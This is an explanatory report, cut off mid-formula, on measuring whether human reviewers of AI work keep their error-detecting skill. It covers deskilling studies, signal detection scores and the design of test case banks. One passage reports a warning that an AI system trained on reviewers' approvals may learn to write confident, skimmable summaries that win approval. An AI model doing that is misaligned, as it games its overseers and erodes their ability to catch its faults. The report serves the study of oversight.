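# Measuring whether human oversight capacity is being maintained over time

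## What oversight capacity is and why it can decline unnoticed

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch what an AI system does and to step in when its output is wrong or harmful. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts error detection among the main ways oversight reduces harm. According to the paper, its success depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's ability to identify them, and on what the overseer can then do about them. People build the ability to identify errors through practice and can lose it, so an organisation that tested its staff when it hired them may know little about their ability three years later. Finding out whether they have maintained it requires repeated tests with comparable results.

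Suppose a software engineer reviews changes that an AI coding system writes. A reviewer is a person who judges whether an AI system's output or action is acceptable. An automated checker first marks suspicious lines, then the engineer looks at the marks, reads the code, and approves or rejects the change. After two years, few serious faults have reached customers. That record suggests the arrangement as a whole is working, but it is poor evidence that the engineer could find a serious fault alone.

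Suppose, for example, that the coding system writes 1,000 changes in a year and 20 of them contain a serious fault. The checker marks 18 of the 20, and the engineer finds one of the remaining two, so together they catch 19. An engineer who had lost the ability to find faults and just rejected whatever the checker marked would still catch 18. The joint detection rate would fall from 95% to 90%, a difference of one fault in a year, and nobody might hear of that fault until it caused trouble. A better test of the engineer's ability would be to switch the checker off and give the engineer a set of changes whose faults someone else has already identified. This would measure the engineer's *unaided performance*, as opposed to *assisted performance*, which is how well the engineer does with the usual tools running.

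In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), a survey of practitioners, 89.8% of respondents said they always or often verify AI-generated code, and more relied on manual review (78.1%) than on automated testing (46.0%). Yet 64.2% named skill degradation as a problem, and the same share named reduced understanding of the generated code. One interviewee had built a project in an unfamiliar technology and could check its behavior but not its code. These responses are opinions about skill rather than test results.

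### Capacity, demand and the gap between them

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines some useful terms. The paper is about AI companies that automate their own research, but the terms fit any organisation that relies on people to check AI work. Under the paper's definition, someone has oversight of a process to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs, and *oversight achieved* is how much it gets. The difference between the two is the *oversight gap*. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to achieve oversight. It includes understanding, which requires sufficient expertise, and the resources to exercise control, such as staff time and monitoring tools.

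An organization's capacity for oversight can differ from the oversight it achieves. A company may employ excellent reviewers but skip the reviews because they cost too much. The demand for oversight also changes. A better AI system may make fewer errors per change but produce far more changes. Capacity can therefore shrink for a long time without widening the gap. If the coding system in the example improves every year, its reviewers may grow steadily worse at finding faults with no visible consequence until a new system makes unfamiliar kinds of errors.

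The human part of oversight capacity can decline even if capacity as a whole does not. Chan and colleagues expect automation to both raise and lower capacity, since AI can supply new monitoring tools while researchers who do less hands-on work lose the ground-level knowledge they need to spot errors. Of the 14 metrics they propose, three concern capacity: experiments on whether a company's oversight systems catch deliberate sabotage, staff surveys, and the number and performance of researchers. None of these scores an individual reviewer's unaided judgement. Chan and colleagues also warn that results from experiments comparing people with AI systems are difficult to compare over time, because human participants differ in skill and human performance is hard to reproduce.

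Testing reviewers can measure one part of oversight capacity, *reviewer competence*, which is how well a reviewer can tell faulty from sound AI work of a stated kind. The kind of work has to be stated because an engineer who is good at reviewing payment code may be unable to find faults in encryption code.

### Three ways to miss the same fault

Suppose the engineer approves a change that contains a serious fault. The engineer may have lost the skill to recognise such a fault. Or the engineer would have recognised it alone, but relied on the checker, which had passed the change. Psychologists call this deference automation bias. Or the engineer may have hardly looked, because hundreds of sound changes in a row had made careful reading feel pointless. The approval looks the same in the company's records each time, but the remedies differ. Practice restores skill, deference calls for a change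 in how the checker presents its results, and inattention may call for shorter shifts or fewer changes per person.

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, propose a way to separate loss of skill from the bias and complacency that automation induces. They argue that the bias and complacency disappear when the automation is removed, whereas the loss of skill remains. This is the reasoning behind testing people with the tool off. It works well for deference, since there is no longer a verdict to defer to, but less well for inattention, because a habit of skimming can outlast the tool that encouraged it. A formal test can also err in the other direction, because people tend to try harder than usual when they know they are being scored. An unaided test therefore comes closest to measuring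 what a reviewer *can* do, and may overstate what the reviewer usually does.

### How practice disappears

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument that automation erodes skill. It describes industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and operators stayed on to monitor them and to take over in an emergency. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge deteriorates too, because people easily retrieve what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

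Bainbridge thought monitoring was difficult too. Vigilance experiments had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge was also concerned that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on experience from running them by hand, which their successors would never have. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

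The parallel with software review is close but not exact, because a plant operator may go months without touching the controls, while a reviewer still reads code every day. The work around the reading seems to shrink. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked developers to rate how programming with AI differs from programming without it. They reported that with AI they did less stepping through code with a debugger, less reading of documentation and somewhat less reviewing of proposed changes, and that they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs. If those self-reports are accurate, AI has removed some of the practice on which a reviewer's skill depends and left some in place, and the net effect on skill is hard to guess.

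Reviewers can't easily notice the effect in themselves. People who give up a job know that their skills are getting rusty, but Macnamara and colleagues point out that a surgeon or radiologist who works with an AI assistant gets no such cue, because they are still working and getting good results while doing less of the thinking. Their 2024 paper was theoretical, and they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill.

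The manager is no better placed to notice, because the manager sees only assisted output. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) makes the same point about the usage data that AI companies collect, which cover tasks and outputs but don't show whether users could have done the work without help. More detailed logs would not solve this problem. If the engineer rejects fewer changes this year than last, the coding system may have improved or the engineer may have got worse, and the count of rejections is the same in both cases.

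### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers, so hospitals use the rate to measure quality.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial that turned the detector on for some days and off for others, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from about three months before the detector arrived with those from about three months after, excluding each centre's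 first 100 colonoscopies after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Across 1,443 unaided examinations, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

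So chance alone is an unlikely explanation. It is much less clear whether the doctors had lost skill, and many of the objections to that interpretation appear in the paper itself.

One concerns the patients. Those in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The analysis allows for both, but the reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, judged that some distortion from differences between the patients probably remained. Workload changed too. The centres did 795 diagnostic examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres used the free capacity for people on the waiting list. Hurried doctors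 find less. (The suspended screening examinations are not in the count, however, so the total workload may have risen by less than these figures suggest.)

Reduced effort could also explain the result. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera back, so nobody can tell whether doctors noticed less while looking or stopped looking sooner. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is closer to inattention than to lost skill.

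A before-and-after comparison also picks up anything else that changed between autumn and winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists time trends and seasonal variation among the explanations still open. Regression to the mean is another possible explanation, because a centre whose first result was high partly by luck will tend to score lower the next time. The centre that started highest, at 39.7%, fell furthest, by 12.1 points. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with the detector on, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the autumn. That pattern could come from a change in patients or working conditions, or from a real loss of skill that the detector only partly made up for.

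Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, accepted the result but disputed its meaning. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. In their view, this is harmful only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They advised hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied in the same correspondence that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that clinical trials would have to determine whether the effect was real.

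A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find that doctors detected fewer polyps after losing access to an AI detector. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the detector, while they used it, and after it was removed. The share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres went from 28.3% before to 27.2% after among the six experienced doctors, and from 31.9% to 36.3% among the seven inexperienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant.

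This is reassuring up to a point. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations on days scattered among days with AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the detector altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that lost skill might return once the tool is gone. An organisation whose reviewers use their checker every day is in the same position as the Polish doctors. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval on the odds of finding a polyp extends down to 0.76 times the original odds, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection, but Pedersen and colleagues caution that the doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which would hide any loss.

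### Skill that never forms

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) often comes up in the same discussions, although it concerns a different problem. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap, and was not significantly faster at the tasks.

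The widest gap was in questions about debugging, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants without AI ran into more errors. The typical participant without AI had three and had to work out each one, while the typical participant with AI had one. How people used the assistant seemed to matter as well. Those who asked it to explain concepts averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who handed it the coding or the debugging averaged below 40%. But each subgroup had only two to seven people, who chose for themselves how to work, so the comparison is only suggestive.

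The participants in this experiment had no prior skill with Trio, so the result is about acquiring skill rather than losing it. It covers a single hour with a chat assistant that is now several generations old. Fan distinguishes the expertise people already hold from the formation of new expertise, and places this experiment in the second category even though the participants were professionals. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses *deskilling* for the erosion of an existing capability and *never-skilling* for the failure to develop one because AI does the work that would have built it. The evidence on learning is mixed. One trial that Fan reviews, with 211 participants, found that access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, mainly among people who used it for explanations.

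Repeated tests show deskilling as a drop from a reviewer's own earlier score. A reviewer who joined after the coding system arrived may have no higher score to drop from, so their scores would look low but stable.

### The vocabulary of repeated testing

The colonoscopy dispute is largely about measurement, and psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental abilities with tests, has terms for what went wrong. Last year the engineer judged 40 AI-written changes with the checker off. Each change is a *case*, and a particular set of cases is a *test version*. Using the same 40 cases again would partly test memory, so this year's test needs new ones. If the new version is harder, the engineer's score will fall even if the engineer is just as skilled. The Polish doctors faced the same problem, because the patients of one winter are in effect a different test version from the patients of the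 previous autumn.

The *standard error* measures how far a result is likely to stray by chance. For a proportion *p* out of *n* cases, it is roughly the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so halving it takes four times as many cases. For the Polish fall of 6.0 points, with all the doctors pooled, the standard error is about 2.3 points. Each doctor did on average only 42 unaided examinations before and 34 after, and with those numbers the standard error of a single doctor's change is about 10 points. A six-point fall for one doctor could therefore easily be due to chance, which is why Budzyń and colleagues urged caution about their results for individual doctors.

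*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. In the Norwegian data, one experienced doctor found polyps in 37%, 35% and 38% of examinations in the three phases, and another in 12%, 13% and 9%. A difference that stable is not due to chance, but it might still come from something other than skill, for instance if one of the two regularly saw older patients.

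That last doubt is about *validity*, the extent to which evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the ability it is said to measure. In every phase of the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors outscored the experienced ones. They may have searched more carefully, but Pedersen and colleagues suspect that beginners may overestimate the size of polyps, which the doctors judged by eye. If so, part of the beginners' lead came from calling small polyps large. The most obvious score for the engineer, the number of faults found, has a similar flaw, because a reviewer who rejected every change would get a perfect score. Researchers therefore often prefer a score such as d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to spot faults from the readiness to raise an alarm.

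## What to score: ability to spot faults, separate from readiness to flag them

Most organisations already record how often their reviewers overrule the AI system, how long a review takes, how many reviewers there are and how much training each has had. Regulators encourage this. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS (2026), lists error detection rate and override frequency as example performance indicators. In its audit guidance, *Human review*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asks organisations to log every override with its reasons, and to check that reviewers have suitable qualifications and manageable caseloads. These records are worth keeping, but a reviewer's competence could fall a long way without changing most of them.

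The override rate, for example, can stay the same while a reviewer finds fewer faults. Suppose the engineer reviews 1,000 changes a year without the checker, and 20 of them are faulty. In the first year the engineer rejects 16 of the faulty changes and 49 of the 980 sound ones, for a total of 65. Two years later the engineer rejects only 8 of the faulty changes but 57 of the sound ones, again a total of 65. The override rate is 6.5% in both years and the approval rate 93.5%, yet the engineer now finds half as many faults. When faults are rare, most rejections are of sound work, so the override rate mainly reflects how often the reviewer wrongly rejects it. An error detection rate would be more useful, but calculating it requires knowing how many faults the engineer missed, which nobody knows in ordinary work.

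Overrides also depend on what managers will tolerate. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how Poland's employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to change a classification, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it, so a low override rate there did not show that the algorithm was good or that advisers were careful. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records, and its performance targets put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy. Many employees processed notices without proper review and still did well on the measures their managers tracked.

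Headcount and training hours are even less direct measures of competence, because they describe what an organisation puts in. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give an example from academic peer review. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8%, and its list of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9%, so the average load rose from 11.6 submissions per chair to 14.1. A count of everyone involved would have shown capacity growing faster than demand. Gan and Gan also doubt that course hours and compulsory clicks show that anyone has learned to find errors.

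### What workflow figures can still warn of

A reviewer who gets faster may have become more expert or may have stopped reading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, therefore propose tracking several measures together. Warning signs include reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviews taking no longer when the AI system's work becomes more complex. They also propose tracking whether reviewers disagree with the system less over time or as its work gets harder, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

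These patterns are easy to record and are good reasons to look more closely, but they are mostly signs of inattention or deference. An engineer who reads a change for twenty minutes, asks sensible questions and still doesn't recognise the fault will trigger none of them. They also become less reliable once people know about them, since reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the page open. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that the monitoring is workplace surveillance whose data an employer could reuse in performance reviews.

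They also warn against treating approvals as evidence of success. If developers train an AI system on tired reviewers' approvals, the system may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The approval rate would then rise because the system had got better at winning approval.

### Hits, false alarms and the decision threshold

A test with known answers removes much of this ambiguity, but the share of faults found is not a sufficient score. Hofer and Schwaninger's *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening* points out that a baggage screener could score highly on that measure by judging most bags dangerous. The paper adds that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many screeners began to stop bags at the smallest uncertainty. These screeners caught more threats but also stopped more harmless bags, and their ability to tell the two apart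 stayed about the same.

The d′ score comes from signal detection theory. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and Gaube and colleagues adopted the idea in their framework. The score is calculated from the *hit rate*, which is the share of faulty cases that the reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of sound cases that the reviewer flags.

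Imagine that each case leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Faulty cases arouse more of it on average, but the amounts vary, so some sound cases look worse than some faulty ones. On a graph, the two kinds of case form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer flags every case whose suspicion exceeds a certain level, the *decision threshold*. A lower threshold catches more faults and stops more sound work, but the curves stay where they are. *Sensitivity*, or d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations:

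d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Half the curve lies below its midpoint, so z(50%) is 0, while z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A reviewer who flags 80% of faulty cases and 20% of sound ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Someone who flags cases at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates and a d′ of zero, however many cases they flag. A second formula, c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], gives the position of the reviewer's threshold for flagging. Zero is neutral, and a negative value means the reviewer is quick to flag.

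In the table below, engineers A and B got identical results last year and took a new test of equal difficulty this year. Half the cases in each test were faulty.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both engineers, last year | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Engineer A, this year | 90% | 34% | 78% | 1.69 | −0.43 |
| Engineer B, this year | 80% | 35% | 72.5% | 1.23 | −0.23 |

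Engineer A's d′ has hardly changed. A now flags work more readily, and so finds more faults but gets slightly fewer verdicts right overall. Engineer B finds exactly as many faults as before but stops far more sound work, and B's d′ has fallen by more than a quarter. Some of that fall could be due to chance, which can easily move d′ by 0.2 on a test of 200 cases. A manager who wants A to return to the old threshold can ask for it, but B needs practice at telling faulty work from sound work.

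*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern like A's in language models that check other models' work. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error. The recommendations came with either no account of how the assistant had reached them or accounts of varying detail. When the evidence wasn't labeled with the restaurant it described, the share of correct verdicts fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most detailed accounts. The hit rate stayed near 100% and d′ stayed between 2.25 and 2.68, while false alarms rose from 39% to 60%.

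So the models had become readier to flag faults, and were probably no less able to spot them. The second conclusion is uncertain because the steady d′ rests on very few misses. The miss rate fell from 1.4% to zero, and when the hit rate is close to 100%, the z function is so steep that a handful of cases can move d′ by more than half a point. A test on which almost everyone finds almost every fault therefore measures d′ poorly.

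The threshold for flagging faults matters separately from the ability to spot them, because the best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In Chen and colleagues' figures, adding a detailed account prevented 7 misses per 1,000 cases but caused 105 extra false alarms, so it was worthwhile only if a miss was at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. The AI system's accuracy also matters. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a general readiness to accept AI advice improves people's results when the AI is more accurate than they are, and can worsen them when it is less accurate.

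However, a test is a poor guide to the threshold a reviewer uses at work. Half the cases in the engineers' test were faulty, compared with 2% in their ordinary work. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) cites several experiments in which people flagged fewer bags, both dangerous and harmless, when dangerous ones were rare. Tools can also move the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that an AI recommendation affects how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers flag too few cases has to examine their ordinary work.

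### Dividing the score between reviewer and checker

Gan and Gan propose a way to divide the credit for an assisted score between the reviewer and the checker. An organisation tests the same people with and without the checker, then scores the checker alone, each time on new cases with known answers.

Their model treats d′ squared as the amount of evidence behind a verdict. The reason for squaring is the same as in averaging measurements. Two equally good and independent measurements, averaged, are more precise than one by a factor of √2 rather than 2. In the same way, two equally good and independent sources of evidence together give a d′ that is √2 times as large as either alone, so it is the squares that add up:

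d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + checker's contribution

Baseline evidence is what people without training in the task can work out about a case. Testing such people unaided gives an estimate of it.

Gan and Gan illustrate the split with a simulated organisation whose reviewers flag 5% of sound cases. Without the checker, they detect 50.0% of errors. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645, their d′ is 1.645 and its square is 2.71. With the checker, they detect 91.1%, which raises d′ to 2.993 and its square to 8.96. The checker contributes the difference, 6.25. Of the remaining 2.71, baseline evidence accounts for 0.25 and human skill for 2.46.

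The split makes it possible to calculate how well a good checker would conceal a loss of skill. Putting smaller values for skill into the same formula, with false alarms still at 5%, gives these detection rates:

| Human skill | Detection without the checker | Detection with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 2.46 (all of it) | 50.0% | 91.1% |
| 1.23 (half) | 33% | 87% |
| 0 (none) | 13% | 82% |

With the checker running, reviewers' detection rate would fall by only four percentage points if they lost half their skill, and by only nine if they lost all of it. Without the checker, reviewers who had lost all their skill would miss seven errors in eight. These rates can be compared only because the false-alarm rate is the same throughout. With their skill intact, the same reviewers would detect 78.9% of errors unaided if they flagged 20% of sound cases instead of 5%.

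### When the parts do not add up

Scoring the checker alone shows how much it *could* contribute. If its errors are unrelated to the reviewers' errors and the reviewers make full use of its evidence, their squared d′ values should add up, with 2.71 for the reviewers and 6.25 for the checker giving 8.96 for the two together. If the reviewers detect only 85% of errors with the checker running, their d′ is 2.68 and its square is 7.19, which is 1.77 below that total.

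Possible causes of the shortfall include shared errors and deference to the checker. If the reviewers and the checker rely on the same incorrect reference document, they will miss the same faults, and the checker will add less than expected from its own score. Gan and Gan note that the shortfall measures the combined effect of the two causes.

To distinguish overlapping errors from deference, an organisation could give each case to some reviewers with the checker and to others without it, and then look at the faulty cases that the checker passed. If the unaided reviewers miss those faults more often than they miss others, their errors overlap with the checker's. If the unaided reviewers catch many of those faults and the aided reviewers don't, the aided reviewers are deferring to the checker.

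People can also trust a checker too little. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked volunteers to judge whether images of orange and blue dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. In their first experiment, people working alone recognised 82% of the orange images and wrongly called 14% of the blue ones orange. With an aid that was right 93% of the time, those figures improved to 90% and 10%. They were therefore right about 90% of the time, and would have done better by copying the aid. Their d′ was 1.06 below what the sum of squares predicts. Their thresholds moved towards the aid's verdict, but by less than its accuracy warranted.

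The combined score helps distinguish these two failings. In Gan and Gan's illustration, reviewers who simply copied the checker would still score 6.25. If the combined score is lower, reviewers must have overruled the checker when it was right.

Part of a shortfall may come from the checker's output format rather than from the reviewers. The squared d′ values can add up fully only if the checker reports a graded score, such as a probability that the change is faulty, because a pass/fail flag discards information. In Bartlett and McCarley's second experiment, the aid gave only a verdict, and d′ was 0.98 below the ideal. The best possible use of that verdict would still have left a gap of about 0.33, so roughly a third of the shortfall came from the format and the rest from how people used it. But people who saw a graded output, showing the strength of the aid's evidence, gained no more from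 the aid than people who saw only its verdict.

Results were worse in a more realistic task. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) had people look for knives in X-ray images with an aid that was also right 93% of the time. Their performance came closest to that of someone who defers to the aid half the time. The participants in the dot experiments had worked with their aid for less than an hour, so long reliance can't explain why they used it badly. An organisation should therefore expect some shortfall from the start and worry more if it grows from year to year.

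The combined score can also exceed the sum, which indicates that people and the checker do better together than their separate scores predict. Retesting the checker alone on cases from current work is also worthwhile. If its score falls, the work may have moved beyond what the checker can handle, and the organisation will know before anyone declares a failure.

### Checking the assumptions

The formula for d′ assumes that both bell curves have the same width (equal variance), but in baggage screening they usually don't. Sterchi and colleagues analysed 21 professional screeners who judged some bags as they normally would and others under an instruction to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. For prohibited items familiar from training, the stricter instruction raised hits from 79% to 90% and false alarms from 9% to 25%. d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, which would imply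 that the screeners had become less able to spot these items. Yet eye-tracking showed that they looked at the prohibited items just as often under the stricter instruction, and they took longer over each image, which should have helped if anything.

The likely explanation is that some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, so suspicion varies more among dangerous bags than among harmless ones. Software faults probably differ in the same way. An alternative measure, d_a, allows for this:

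d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the sound cases divided by the standard deviation of the faulty cases. With s set to 0.6, the screeners' score rose only slightly, from 2.03 to 2.08.

The choice can change the conclusion about a reviewer. With s at 0.6, engineer A's score would rise from 1.63 to 1.85, so A would have become more able as well as more suspicious. Engineer B's would still fall, from 1.63 to 1.30. The error can also hide a real decline, because d′ may drift upwards if reviewers flag a little less every year.

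Confidence ratings can be used to estimate s. In a second experiment, Sterchi and colleagues had 124 screeners judge each bag and then rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The two answers combine into a ten-step scale from certainly harmless to certainly dangerous. Each of the nine boundaries between steps can serve as a threshold with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. With equal variance, plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) would give a straight line with a slope of 1, but the average slope was 0.54.

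The line isn't always straight. Hofer and Schwaninger found bent lines when 62 people searched bags for explosives, especially after training. They recommended reporting A′ alongside d′. Sterchi and colleagues later found that A′ also fell when screeners merely became more suspicious. They recommended d_a with a slope of 0.5 as the companion to d′ when there are no confidence ratings. Gan and Gan's sum of squares also depends on equal variance, so an organisation that finds a slope far from 1 should treat the split between skill and checker as approximate.

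The sum also assumes independence, meaning that the checker and the reviewers don't tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases. Gan and Gan suggest comparing their errors case by case and testing whether the checker adds the same amount to d′ squared for strong and weak reviewers. If it adds more for strong reviewers, perhaps because its output takes expertise to interpret, then the contributions of reviewer skill and the checker aren't separate and can't simply be added.

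### When a verdict is not enough

If reviewers can only approve or reject, a test usually needs to score only their verdicts. Many reviewers can also refer doubtful cases to a colleague, but this helps only if they recognize when they might be wrong, so a test for them should score confidence as well. Chen and colleagues found large differences among the models they tested in how well confidence tracked correctness. On a scale of 0 to 100, Google's Gemma 3 averaged 91.3 when it correctly accepted a recommendation and 75.6 when it wrongly rejected one. The figures for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next were 94.9 and 94.4, so no rule for referring low-confidence cases would have caught its mistakes. Testers can make the same comparison for human reviewers by asking one extra question per case.

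Written explanations are necessary when a reviewer could be right by accident. An engineer may reject a faulty change because the variable names are confusing and never notice the security hole. Chen and colleagues therefore counted *right-reason hits*, in which the model also named the actual error, and 98.1% of hits qualified. Explanations can also show why false alarms happen. When the evidence had no labels, the reason given for about 60% of the wrong rejections was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. That complaint disappeared when labels were added. A reviewer who gives such a reason needs a better display rather than more training. Somebody has to mark the explanations, but markers can be consistent. Two people who independently marked a sample of 103 reached an agreement of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

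The test should limit time or score it separately, because people can become more accurate by taking longer. Under the stricter instruction, Sterchi and colleagues' screeners took 11.2 seconds on average to clear a harmless bag correctly, up from 6.8. An engineer whose d′ stays the same from year to year but who takes twice as long has lost speed, which d′ does not measure. Gan and Gan's model also leaves out speed. If a reviewer's job is to stop an AI agent's action before it takes effect, the test should impose the same deadline as the job and count a late flag as a miss.

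## Choosing hard cases and fixing the right answers

Calculating d′ requires cases with known right answers. The cases also have to be hard enough that a reviewer who is losing skill starts to get them wrong. An organisation that plans to test its reviewers for years needs a stock of such cases, called a *case bank*, from which it can assemble new versions of the test.

The first step is to state which errors matter, because "faults in AI-written code" is too broad to test. Gan and Gan recommend specifying the class of errors, when reviewers must detect them, and what information reviewers would still have without the checker. For the engineer, the class might be changes that let one customer read another's data, which the engineer would have to find before release using the source code and its documentation. Gan and Gan also advise testing unaided reviewers on the cases they would face if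 the checker failed, so the bank of test cases needs unfamiliar work as well as ordinary work.

### Writing a blueprint

A *blueprint* fixes how many cases of each type every test version contains. US law sets a very simple one for testing the specialists who examine Pap smears, which are samples of cells from the cervix, for cancer and the lesions that precede it. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, a test has 10 or 20 slides, with at least one from each of four categories: unsatisfactory, normal or benign, low-grade lesion, and high-grade lesion or cancer. The other six slides of a ten-slide test can come from any category, and "normal or benign" covers healthy cells, several infections and tissue that is repairing itself.

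Some of these subtypes are harder than others. Crothers, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *False-Positive Papanicolaou (PAP) Test Rates in the College of American Pathologists*, found that readers mistook repair for a high-grade lesion or cancer in 4.7% of their answers, but made the same mistake with a yeast infection in only 0.4%. Equally skilled readers would therefore raise fewer false alarms on a test with more yeast cases and fewer repair cases. A test blueprint for code review should specify the sound cases as carefully as the faulty ones, and some of the sound cases should look suspicious.

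The test should also fix the ratio of faulty to sound cases. For reviewers who find half of all errors and flag 5% of sound work, Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. With 400 sound cases, the standard error falls to 0.16. Adding those 300 cases to the faulty side instead would reduce it only to about 0.22, because at a low false-alarm rate most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases.

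### Collecting candidates

Past incidents are an obvious source of hard cases, since the fault was real and got past a reviewer. However, colleagues may remember them, and they show what an older AI system got wrong. Near misses, such as a fault that a second reviewer caught an hour before release, are usually more numerous if people record them. Cases that divided experts are likely to be hard, but some have no defensible right answer.

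These sources, such as incident reports and disputes, all depend on somebody having noticed a problem, so the bank will contain too few faults that everyone missed. One way to find such faults is to examine a random sample of approved work far more thoroughly than usual.

If dangerous faults are still too rare to fill a test, the organisation can make cases by *seeding*, which means inserting a known fault into work that someone has already verified. Gan and Gan point out that software testers have long planted faults in programs, and that reactor operators practise on simulated emergencies for much the same reason.

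### Difficulty and discrimination

Next, the organisation tries the candidates out on reviewers of varying ability. A case's *difficulty* is the ability a reviewer needs to have an even chance of getting it right. Its *discrimination* is how sharply that chance rises with ability. A standard formula combines the two. In the notation of Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, who used it to simulate test scores, a person of ability θ succeeds with probability

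P = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.7a(θ − b)))

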